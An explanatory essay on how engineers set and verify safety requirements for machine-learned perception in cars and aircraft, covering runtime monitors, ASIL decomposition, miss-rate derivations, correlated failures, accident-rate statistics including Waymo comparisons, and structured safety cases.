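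A more complete guarantee is possible when the danger does not depend on perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that helps a driver stay in lane. A violent steering movement could throw the car off the road before the driver can react, so engineers limit the steering force with a simple mechanism that works without sensing the road. The car can still drift out of its lane, but the driver can correct that, so the limit is enough only while the driver is watching the road.

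### A lookup table that could do the whole job

In the last of the eight patterns, input partitioning, different channels handle different inputs, and at least one channel is not learned. Fenn and colleagues illustrate it with a hybrid collision-avoidance system for drones that Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021. The underlying system, ACAS Xu, uses a table to look up which way to turn for each combination of variables such as distance, direction and speed. The table is too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less memory. The hybrid keeps and uses the original table entries wherever they could not confirm that the networks agree with the table.

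This arrangement doesn't lower the assurance level the networks need. Each channel is the only source of advice for its share of the inputs, so each needs the assurance level of the whole function, just as a single channel would. The table could do the whole job alone, and engineers use the networks only to save memory and power.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed the idea further under the name Safety Nets. They compared their networks with simplified versions of the table at every grid point, meaning every combination of inputs in the table, and stored each disagreement as a correction. The networks gave the right advice at 99.65 per cent of points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77 per cent for vertical ones. With the corrections, the two systems took up 4.76 and 222.83 mebibytes, against at least 4,096 for a purely table-based ACAS X. Every answer at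 a grid point is correct by construction, and a less accurate network only needs more corrections. Between grid points, the system uses the answer from the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover those cases.

The saving is smaller than it looks because the 4,096 MiB figure is for a fuller system. The simplified horizontal version has about 2.2 million grid points and the vertical one about 36 million. At one byte per piece of advice, plain tables for these versions would need only about 2 and 35 MiB respectively, less than the Safety Nets themselves. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a full-scale system to be considerably larger.

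The method works because the table already contains the correct answer for every input it covers, but nobody has such a table for detecting pedestrians in camera images.

### Giving the monitor a simpler task

A monitor for perception can be much simpler than the component it checks if it has a narrower task. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) give a self-driving car a safety layer that detects obstacles without identifying them. They argue that a car can avoid a collision if it detects which areas are occupied. In one of four fatal crashes they list, the software ignored a pedestrian after reclassifying them.

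The safety layer uses a conventional algorithm that separates lidar measurements of the ground from those of obstacles. Bansal and colleagues analysed when this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle and obtained a condition of the form

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

where *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the equipment. Suppose *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The algorithm will then detect an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. If the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can stop in that distance from about 78 kilometres an hour. An obstacle 20 centimetres high is certain to be detected only within 10 metres, which limits the car to about 33 kilometres an hour.

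The designers can therefore state what the monitor will catch and how slowly the car must drive for it to be useful. The monitor detects one dangerous kind of failure in the learned component, but not every failure. Its guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The safety layer is also overcautious, because it may stop the car for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by letting the safety layer use the lane markings that the learned system detects. The safety layer still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for those in a neighbouring lane.

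Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* allows it when the output and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. The safety layer may not use anything the detector depends on, because one error could then mislead both the safety layer and the detector. It also may not use outputs that depend on the detector, since these would create a loop that the mathematical model cannot handle.

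Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation, with ten runs for each arrangement and no other traffic. When the learned system missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the car without a safety layer crashed every time. The cars with *Perception Simplex* and *Synergistic Simplex* stopped every time but never finished the route. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car crashed. The car without a safety layer completed all ten runs, the one with *Perception Simplex* completed one, and the one with *Synergistic Simplex* completed seven.

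In a separate simulator, the safety layer also sent the planner information about obstacles so that the planner could route around them, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The tests do not show how the two kinds of communication would work together, because each ran on different driving software.

These results suggest that lane information makes the safety layer less disruptive, but the tests assumed that lane detection was always correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, which a car also needs to be safe. But their definition of independence doesn't rule out lane and obstacle detection failing together. Both may use the same camera, which low sun could blind.

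Their formulas show how much this could matter. Suppose that a lane error by itself leads to an accident 20 per cent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both functions fail together, the probability of an accident is 92 per cent without a safety layer, 20 per cent with *Perception Simplex* and 56 per cent with *Synergistic Simplex*. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the increase but consider double failures outside either design's guarantee. An aviation engineer would probably object, because in *Synergistic Simplex* a failure in the learned system can disable part of the monitor, which the third condition for a level A wrapper rules out.

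### Integrity levels in cars

Carmakers share out assurance in a similar way under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. It uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which run from A to D. D is the most demanding, the reverse of the order in aviation. QM, which ranks below A, requires only ordinary quality management. A requirement normally inherits the highest level of any requirement it comes from, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018).

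Engineers can lower these levels through ASIL decomposition, in which two redundant elements share a requirement. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted combinations:

| Original level | Levels of the two elements |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, or B and B |
| C | B and A |
| B | A and A |
| Any | The original level and QM |

The last row resembles runtime assurance, because one element carries the whole burden and the other can be as complex as its designers like.

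When engineers decompose a safety requirement across two elements, the elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. Two cameras running the same software would not qualify, because one programming error would affect both. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends decomposing requirements as early as possible, while engineers can still choose an architecture with suitable elements.

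Learned components make independence harder to establish. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) reports that even the most diverse networks in its experiments made errors with a correlation close to 0.6, where independent errors would have a correlation of zero. The experiments used simple classification tasks rather than real traffic, but they show that engineers cannot assume two networks will make independent errors just because their designs differ.

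The requirement that each element be sufficient alone was a problem for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Werling and colleagues describe its architecture in simplified form. A "comfort channel" normally drives the car, using all the sensors together. Three safety channels, based on radar, camera and lidar, each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If at least two detect that it is too close and the comfort channel has not reacted enough, the car brakes.

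Because two channels must agree, a software error in one of them cannot cause or prevent braking by itself as long as the other two work. However, no channel can meet the original requirement alone, because every sensor sometimes misses a vehicle even when nothing is broken. This is why BMW's engineers need three channels, and also why they may not develop any of them to a lower level. In the example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the requirement has level B, so all three channels must keep that level.

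Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard, but the rule has some justification. If a software error disables the radar channel, the camera and lidar must both detect the vehicle, and an occasional miss by either, which the vote would otherwise have corrected, can cause a crash. Whether a lower level is acceptable therefore depends on both how often sensors miss vehicles and how often software fails.

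*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying decomposition inside a single large neural network. A separate part of the network would process each type of sensor data, and the network would then merge the results into a shared representation. If the camera failed, the lidar data could still support a reduced service.

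The proposal could make a car more tolerant of a broken sensor, but it is a weak case of decomposition because all the data pass through a shared part of the network, where one error can affect everything. In the suggested implementation, the software also converts lidar measurements into an image aligned with the camera's view before the network processes them, so the two paths meet early. Kirchner and colleagues have not built or tested the design, and they leave the question of how to verify its independence to future work.

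ISO 26262 also assumes that switching off a faulty function makes a car safe, as the active-monitor pattern assumes for aircraft. That works for a lane-keeping aid with an attentive driver, but an automated car has to keep driving at least until it reaches a safe place to stop. Its fallback system therefore needs its own perception, planning and brakes, or has to share them with the system that failed.

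Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could let engineers calculate how software faults and sensor limitations combine, and set the level of each channel accordingly. The industry would first have to agree on the calculation's assumptions, including how independently the channels fail.

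## From a system safety target to figures for a learned component

Before engineers can calculate how faults and sensor limitations combine, they need a tolerable rate of harm for the whole vehicle and a way to turn it into a figure for each component. For a pedestrian detector, that figure is usually a miss rate. The calculation is short, but its result depends on when the detector misses people as well as how often.

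In an illustrative case with invented figures, a car's makers accept one harmful collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving. Once an hour, the car meets a pedestrian it would hit if it did not brake. If the detector misses that person, a backup can still stop the car, but the backup fails 1 time in 100. With *p* as the detector's miss rate per encounter, the makers need

*p* × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

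so the detector may miss 1 encounter in 100,000. This assumes that the backup's failures are unrelated to the detector's. If the two share a camera and always fail together, the car hits someone once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target, although the detector still meets its figure.

Developers usually test detectors on individual images rather than whole encounters. Suppose the car's detector gets ten images of each pedestrian, and one successful detection is enough to make the car brake. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of images and the misses are independent, it misses a pedestrian in all ten images 1 time in 10 billion. If it always misses the same pedestrians, it overlooks 1 in 10 of them. The first rate is far lower than the target requires and the second is 10,000 times too high, so engineers cannot tell from the 10 per cent figure alone whether the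 detector is good enough.

### A network that looks for runway signs

Pai (2025) works through a full derivation for an aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. While the aircraft taxies, a neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. Because the crew's lookout remains the main protection, a missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which regulators allow a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

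Aviation engineers normally set numerical failure targets only for hardware and rely on assurance levels for software. Like conventional software, a trained network that has stopped learning is predictable, since it always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai still assigns it a failure probability, defined as the share of images it gets wrong when each kind of image appears as often as it does in service. This probability depends on the surroundings as well as the network, so the same network could have a different failure probability at other airports.

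Pai adapts an earlier safety assessment that used a fault tree to divide the allowance among possible causes. The assessment set a limit for missed signs of 4 in 10,000 flights, then halved it on the assumption that an average flight lasts four hours and involves two signs. The learned component is therefore allowed to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

The next step is to work out how many chances the network has to detect a sign. The aircraft taxies at up to 15.4 metres a second, and the network must detect signs from 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared. Reacting and braking use up about 66 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. At roughly ten images a second, the network gets 12 images, the number Pai uses.

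Conventional software then confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It overlooks the sign if there are 7 or more misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the probability of overlooking the sign is

P(overlooked) = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* images the network misses. This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability down to about 1 in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. To test the network, Pai calculates that engineers would need at least 26,393 independent images, so they could not count successive frames of one sign separately.

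The requirement of 0.1 also depends on the confirmation rule. The network could miss up to 17.7 per cent of images if five detections were enough, but only 8.7 per cent if seven were required. The earlier assessment used a different probability model and allowed 19 per cent with five detections. By Pai's formula, that combination would overlook about 1 sign in 2,500, twice the target rate.

A looser rule would probably also produce more false warnings. Pai does not model these, because the example assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this assumption makes the requirements too optimistic. The example also assumes a working camera and error-free data links.

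### Misses that come together

Successive images of a sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. A faded sign is still faded a tenth of a second later. Pai argues in defence that the formula only sets the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the component on realistic, related images. The table shows how much the dependence between images matters, using three invented networks that each miss 10 per cent of images.

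| How the misses occur | Signs overlooked | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter |
| 1 sign in 100 missed in every image, other misses independent | About 1 in 100 | 50 times |
| 1 sign in 10 missed in every image, no other misses | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

All three networks meet the requirement for single images, but only the first meets the safety target. Pai argues that the detailed requirements satisfy the target "by construction", but the requirement on single images does so only if the misses are independent. The other two networks would fail Pai's first requirement, which limits how often the whole component may overlook a sign. Engineers can check that requirement only on complete approaches to signs, not on single images, however many they collect.

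Another of Pai's requirements limits misses to 18.7 per cent of the images in a sequence, which in practice means two out of 12. A sign that the network never detects would break this limit. But a network whose misses were independent and occurred at the permitted rate would also break it in about one sequence in nine, so engineers could not apply it strictly to every sequence.

The same problem arises on roads. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so successive misses are correlated. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stationary vehicle. Its tracking software retains the vehicle through short gaps but drops it after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A detector that missed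 every second image, a miss rate of 50 per cent, would never cause this crash, but one with a much lower average rate could cause it with a single run of 14 misses.

Engineers still have a strong reason to derive component figures, because testing whole vehicles takes so much data. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, these results imply that the car will fail to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Tests of the whole car would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

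However, the three totals do not show which pedestrians each sensor missed. If the one pedestrian the second sensor missed was also one of the two the third sensor missed, the car would have failed to brake once in those 1,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence, and their wider method includes an analysis of dependence.

### From a safety requirement to pixels

Pai's network has to recognise one standard sign. For components with broader tasks, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for building an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the component is safe enough in its context. The first two stages turn system safety requirements into requirements on the learned component.

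In the first stage, engineers examine how the component could contribute to hazards, given the system's architecture and operating environment. They then allocate safety requirements to it that do not mention any machine-learning measure. In one example, a detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. A backup or a human supervisor may reduce what the detector has to achieve, but the engineers should allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

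In the second stage, the engineers translate this into terms they can test on a model. The rectangle the detector draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest rectangle that would contain the person. The detector must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Besides these performance requirements, it must meet robustness requirements, such as working across the expected range of lighting and whatever pose a person is in.

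Each number needs a justification from outside the model. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 5 pixels correspond to 25 centimetres at 50 metres but only 5 centimetres at 10 metres. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. If it means the share of images the detector judges correctly, and 95 per cent of the test images contain no people, a detector that never reported a person would score 0.95 and pass.

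Hawkins and colleagues present these figures as examples and do not derive them from a rate of harm. They ask engineers to validate such requirements through expert review, or by checking in simulation whether a system that meets them behaves safely. A simulation could show the effect of misses that coincide, if the engineers include them. The method takes the system safety requirements as given, and its assurance case explicitly assumes that the engineers have allocated them correctly.

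Werling and colleagues find a similar gap in the car industry's standards. ISO 21448, which covers hazards from the limitations of working components, recommends breaking a vehicle's risk target down into figures for its components but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on AI, assumes that engineers have already done this breakdown. Pai's derivation is valuable mainly because it shows how to do this for one component, including the assumptions that make it possible.

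### Why "detect pedestrians" is hard to specify

Programmers cannot write a rule that distinguishes every image of a pedestrian from all other images, so part of the specification is in the training examples and the labels people give them. Hawkins and colleagues note that developers find this convenient but it causes problems with rare events, which may hardly appear in the data.

*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that labels need requirements of their own, and asks how annotators should treat a reflection of a pedestrian. If some annotators mark reflections and others do not, the network learns from contradictory examples. Someone also has to decide which point counts as the position of a partly hidden person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the part of the body nearest the road, which makes sense only because of how the car will use the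 position.

Labels can make a large difference to measured performance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which three eye specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by settling their disagreements. The same model had 30 per cent fewer errors with the second set of labels.

An average miss rate also counts all errors equally, even though misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much more dangerous than misreading it as 30. Engineers can weight errors by how dangerous they are, or set separate limits for the worst ones.

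Averages can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians by day and 80 per cent at night, and night images make up a tenth of the test set. Its overall score is 97.1 per cent, but a car used only at night would miss one pedestrian in five. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) therefore proposes attaching explicit operating conditions to each performance requirement, whereas the York method lists performance and robustness separately.

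Defining those conditions is a separate task. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study an automated parking system that must not hit pedestrians while moving. They use hazard analysis to identify relevant conditions, such as fog, rain, lighting and speed, then refine the limits with rules learned from simulations. Some of their published rules conflict. One excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres an hour, while another accepts speeds above 57 in the same light and fog when there is little rain. Engineers would have to resolve the conflict before using the rules as a specification.

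Even a clear operational design domain does not describe what the network has learned. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A rare European sign is inside the detector's domain, unlike a Chinese sign, but the network may not learn it from a handful of training images. The developers may also choose training settings that give the best overall score but leave the network unable to recognise one sign.

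Better notation makes probabilistic requirements more precise, but engineers still have to choose the probabilities and the conditions under which they apply. In a case study of aircraft perception, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) shows that engineers can write these requirements in restricted English and have a tool called FRET translate them into formal logic.

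### Requirements that fall behind the product

A figure that was right at the start of a project can become wrong without anyone changing it. Suppose an update slows Pai's sign detector, so it processes only 6 images in the available time instead of 12. It still misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, so it still meets its requirement. But if the system still requires 6 detections, the detector must now find the sign in every image, and the system overlooks 47 per cent of signs even when the misses are independent. If the engineers reduce the threshold to 3 detections, the system still overlooks about 1 sign in 800, six times the target.

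In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) use the term "requirements debt" for incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements that accumulate and make later work harder. They interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mainly from the Swedish car industry, for about an hour each between March and June 2025. They sorted more than 800 passages from the transcripts into themes. Two researchers coded the passages independently, with good agreement.

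The interviews suggest that the debt builds up in several ways. In "semantic drift", developers retrain a model and its behaviour moves away from the documented requirements. A validation backlog forms when updates arrive faster than engineers can test them. Safety evidence also goes out of date when engineers change the architecture or their methods of risk analysis. For example, they may need to recalibrate the software that combines the sensor data after adding a new sensor, and if they postpone this, the documents no longer match the car.

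A machine-learning engineer at Cruise told the researchers that a model may get worse at something if the loss is "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This is reasonable, since few updates improve everything, but whether the trade-off is safe depends on how the rest of the car uses the model's output, so somebody has to repeat the system-level analysis. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of postponed checks and updating the safety case whenever developers retrain the model.

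Saeeda and Abraham's study identifies plausible causes of the debt but does not measure its size or link it to accidents. Many quotations describe new technology or changing expectations, and the researchers themselves infer that these lead to debt. The interviewers asked about changing requirements, which would have encouraged people to talk about change. The study refers to 13 companies, but its table of interviewees names only 11.

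### Using failures to revise requirements

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the first requirements for a learned component will be incomplete, and uses the component's failures to improve them. Its framework, REAL, builds on Zave and Jackson's scheme, in which assumptions about the world and a specification together guarantee that a requirement is met. A collision under conditions the system should handle is a counterexample to that guarantee. Engineers group similar failures, identify the obstacle behind them, and decide whether to change the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions.

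The researchers tested the framework on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector called YOLOv5 and a simple braking controller. A search program generated scenarios likely to cause failures, and the team then varied one condition at a time. The car consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. Short distances, clothing and fog caused further failures. The team then tried several changes to the system:

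| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking continued at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in previously failing scenarios fell from 100 per cent to none in normal weather, and the car also braked successfully in fog |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5 per cent, and the failures with children and fog remained |
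| Partial braking from 30 per cent confidence, full braking above 85 per cent | Collisions with children fell from 100 to 8 per cent, or 2 of 25 runs |

The last change made the car much less dangerous without altering the detector, because the controller made better use of the detector's uncertain outputs. The acceptable miss rate therefore depended on the braking rule. Earlier braking probably also causes more needless stops, but the team did not report how many.

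Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so this delay alone is unlikely to explain the failures. The original detector had learned from a general collection of images, while the further training used examples from the same simulator as the tests, so part of the improvement may come from learning what simulated children look like.

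The experiments show that failures can lead engineers to missing requirements, but they don't show that REAL finds them better than another method would. The study had no comparison group and involved no practitioners, and the researchers grouped the failures by hand. Users of the framework must also make the difficult judgement of which conditions the system should handle. The researchers decided that the car should handle moderate fog but that extreme fog was outside its domain. If they had excluded moderate fog too, the failures in fog would no longer have counted against the requirement, although a car that drove into such fog would have been just as likely to hit a child.

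## Verifying a property that no single component has

Engineers can have reliable figures for every component and still not know whether the whole vehicle is safe. The most direct way to find out is to run the vehicle and count its accidents. But when accidents are rare enough to be acceptable, it takes a very long time to observe enough of them, so engineers also need arguments that combine test results with knowledge of the design.

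### Hours without an accident

Suppose harmful accidents occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in *T* hours is then exp(−λ*T*). After a clean record of *T* hours, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is the rate at which

exp(−λ*T*) = 0.05

This gives λ*T* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/*T*.

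The target in the earlier example was one harmful collision in 10 million hours. To demonstrate it, the makers need 30 million hours without one, which would take one car about 3,400 years of continuous driving, or 1,000 cars 3.4 years. If one such collision happens, the total rises to about 47 million hours, even if the car meets the target. The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

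In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that showing such software is reliable enough would take an infeasible amount of testing. They also argued that engineers could not avoid this by testing two versions of a program for a moderate time each and multiplying the failure rates, because showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing.

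Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did a similar calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. They estimated that 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

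All these figures hold only if the accident rate stays the same, and new software can change it. If 1,000 cars get an update every six weeks, they drive about a million hours on each version. A clean record on one version shows only that its rate is below about 3 in a million hours, which is 30 times the target. The company can combine the records of successive versions only if it has reason to think no update made the car more dangerous, and clean hours on the old version are not such a reason. New surroundings raise the same problem, since years of safe driving in Phoenix are little evidence that the car is safe in snow.

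Knowledge of the design can make a clean record more informative. If engineers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally likely, a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another *n*. If instead careful development has made them 90 per cent confident, before any testing, that the system contains no fault that could cause the failure, then after *n* hours without failure the chance of one in the next *n* is below 3 per cent, even on the worst assumption about the other 10 per cent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses this approach, known as conservative Bayesian inference. It depends on the engineers' initial confidence, which they would struggle to justify for a learned component because they do not know in detail how it works.

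### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The company counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and calculates the human crash rate from police and mileage records for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had already applied the same method to 56.7 million miles of driving in a peer-reviewed journal.

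ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. The researchers started with 736 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles and estimated which ones a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent qualified, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver. Jacobs gives the IIHS study's crash rates in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

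| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any that police would probably hear about |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

For injury crashes alone, the IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two results are not fully independent, since both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo files and mileage that it discloses. But moderate errors in the method would not reverse either result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 74 per cent. If the IIHS had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as it counted, the company's rate would double to 2.56 per million miles, still 37 per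 cent below the human rate.

The comparison is with the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it cannot adjust the human rate for time of day, and the cities in its data get little snow. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, against 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes tend to be less severe. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

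Deaths are still too rare to establish on their own whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's record includes at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed when another car hit him. With one death in that distance, the upper bound on the rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than that, as its data on serious injuries suggest. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58.

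The comparison omits some harms. To match police records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its own vehicle. If a stalled robotaxi caused two other cars to collide or delayed an ambulance, neither event would count against it. The nearly 1,600 stoppages during the San Francisco power cut therefore hardly affect these figures, although they were a failure of the whole fleet in its surroundings.

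Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before it releases a version of the software, using what it calls a safety case. It presents the crash data as a check afterwards, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such cases for a British defence laboratory, build them from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect the two. They add "side claims", which justify a step in an argument. The automated car with a radar-based emergency check could have this short case, with invented figures:

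| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The car has at most one harmful collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours |
| Supporting claims | It has to brake for a pedestrian at most once an hour; the detector misses at most 1 of these people in 100,000; the emergency check misses at most 1 in 100 |
| Argument | The car hits someone only if both functions miss the same person, so the engineers multiply the rates |
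| Side claim | The misses of the two functions are unrelated |
| Evidence | Traffic records, tests on complete encounters, the wiring diagram |

Engineers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. Suppose a reviewer points out that spray from a lorry can cover the camera and the radar at once. The test results for each function are still correct, but they no longer support the main claim, because the side claim is false. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. Two harmful collisions in the first million hours would rebut the claim, even if nobody could find a mistake in the argument.

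To deal with the spray, the engineers could measure how often both sensors fail together, fit one somewhere cleaner, or make the car slow down behind lorries. They could also restrict the claim to dry roads, but then they would have to show that the car does not drive on wet ones.

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists the design, the development process, earlier experience and formal analysis as sources of evidence besides testing. In the example, a wiring diagram can show in minutes that the two functions have separate power supplies, while a road test might run for years before a shared supply failed.

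Many arguments support a claim about a whole system by checking each item in a list, such as all the components or all the hazards. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept this step as conclusive only if there is evidence that the list is complete and that the claim "distributes over its elements", meaning that it holds for the whole if it holds for each item. The argument that a car is safe because each component is safe fails this test because safety is not composable. An assurance case makes the engineers state why they think the evidence about the components supports the claim about the system, so a reviewer can disagree with a specific statement, but it does not remove the difficulty.

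Doubts about a safety case can also come from outside safety engineering. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a Chinese paper on terminology, imagines a safety case claiming that an automated car has a countermeasure for every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs a version that changes the perception system's thresholds. The safety claim is now false, though nothing was wrong with the hazard analysis. Zhao points out that because Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, a reviewer who reads only of an *anquan* problem may ask for more hazard analysis when the case needs evidence about update signatures.

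### Cases built from modules

Writing a single safety case for a whole system takes a lot of work if the system keeps changing. Aircraft makers ran into this problem with integrated modular avionics, in which functions share a set of general-purpose computers and designers can move functions between them. Ten functions on five computers can be arranged in nearly 10 million ways (5¹⁰). Bate and Kelly (2003), in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, note that it is impractical to justify every possible arrangement, and that justifying only one loses the benefit of being able to change it.

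One proposal is to divide the safety case into modules that match the components. Where one module depends on a claim that another module supports, engineers mark that claim as an "away goal". For example, a health monitor might watch a component that performs a control calculation. If the monitor relies on the component's reports of its own condition, engineers record what the component guarantees in a contract, which they revisit whenever the monitor or the component changes.

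For the automated car, the planner's module might contain the away goal that the detector confirms a pedestrian within 0.5 seconds. If the developers replace the detector with one that takes 0.4 seconds, they need new evidence for the detector, but the planner's evidence still applies. If the new detector takes 0.8 seconds, the contract fails and the planner's team learns of the change, which it did not in the earlier version of this example.

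This works only if the contracts cover every way the components affect each other. Bate and Kelly's method requires engineers to have first shown that the architecture keeps the functions apart, so that one cannot, for instance, use up another's processor time. Someone also has to check that each contract means the same thing on both sides, that the contracts together support the claim about the whole system, and that no hazard between two modules has been missed.

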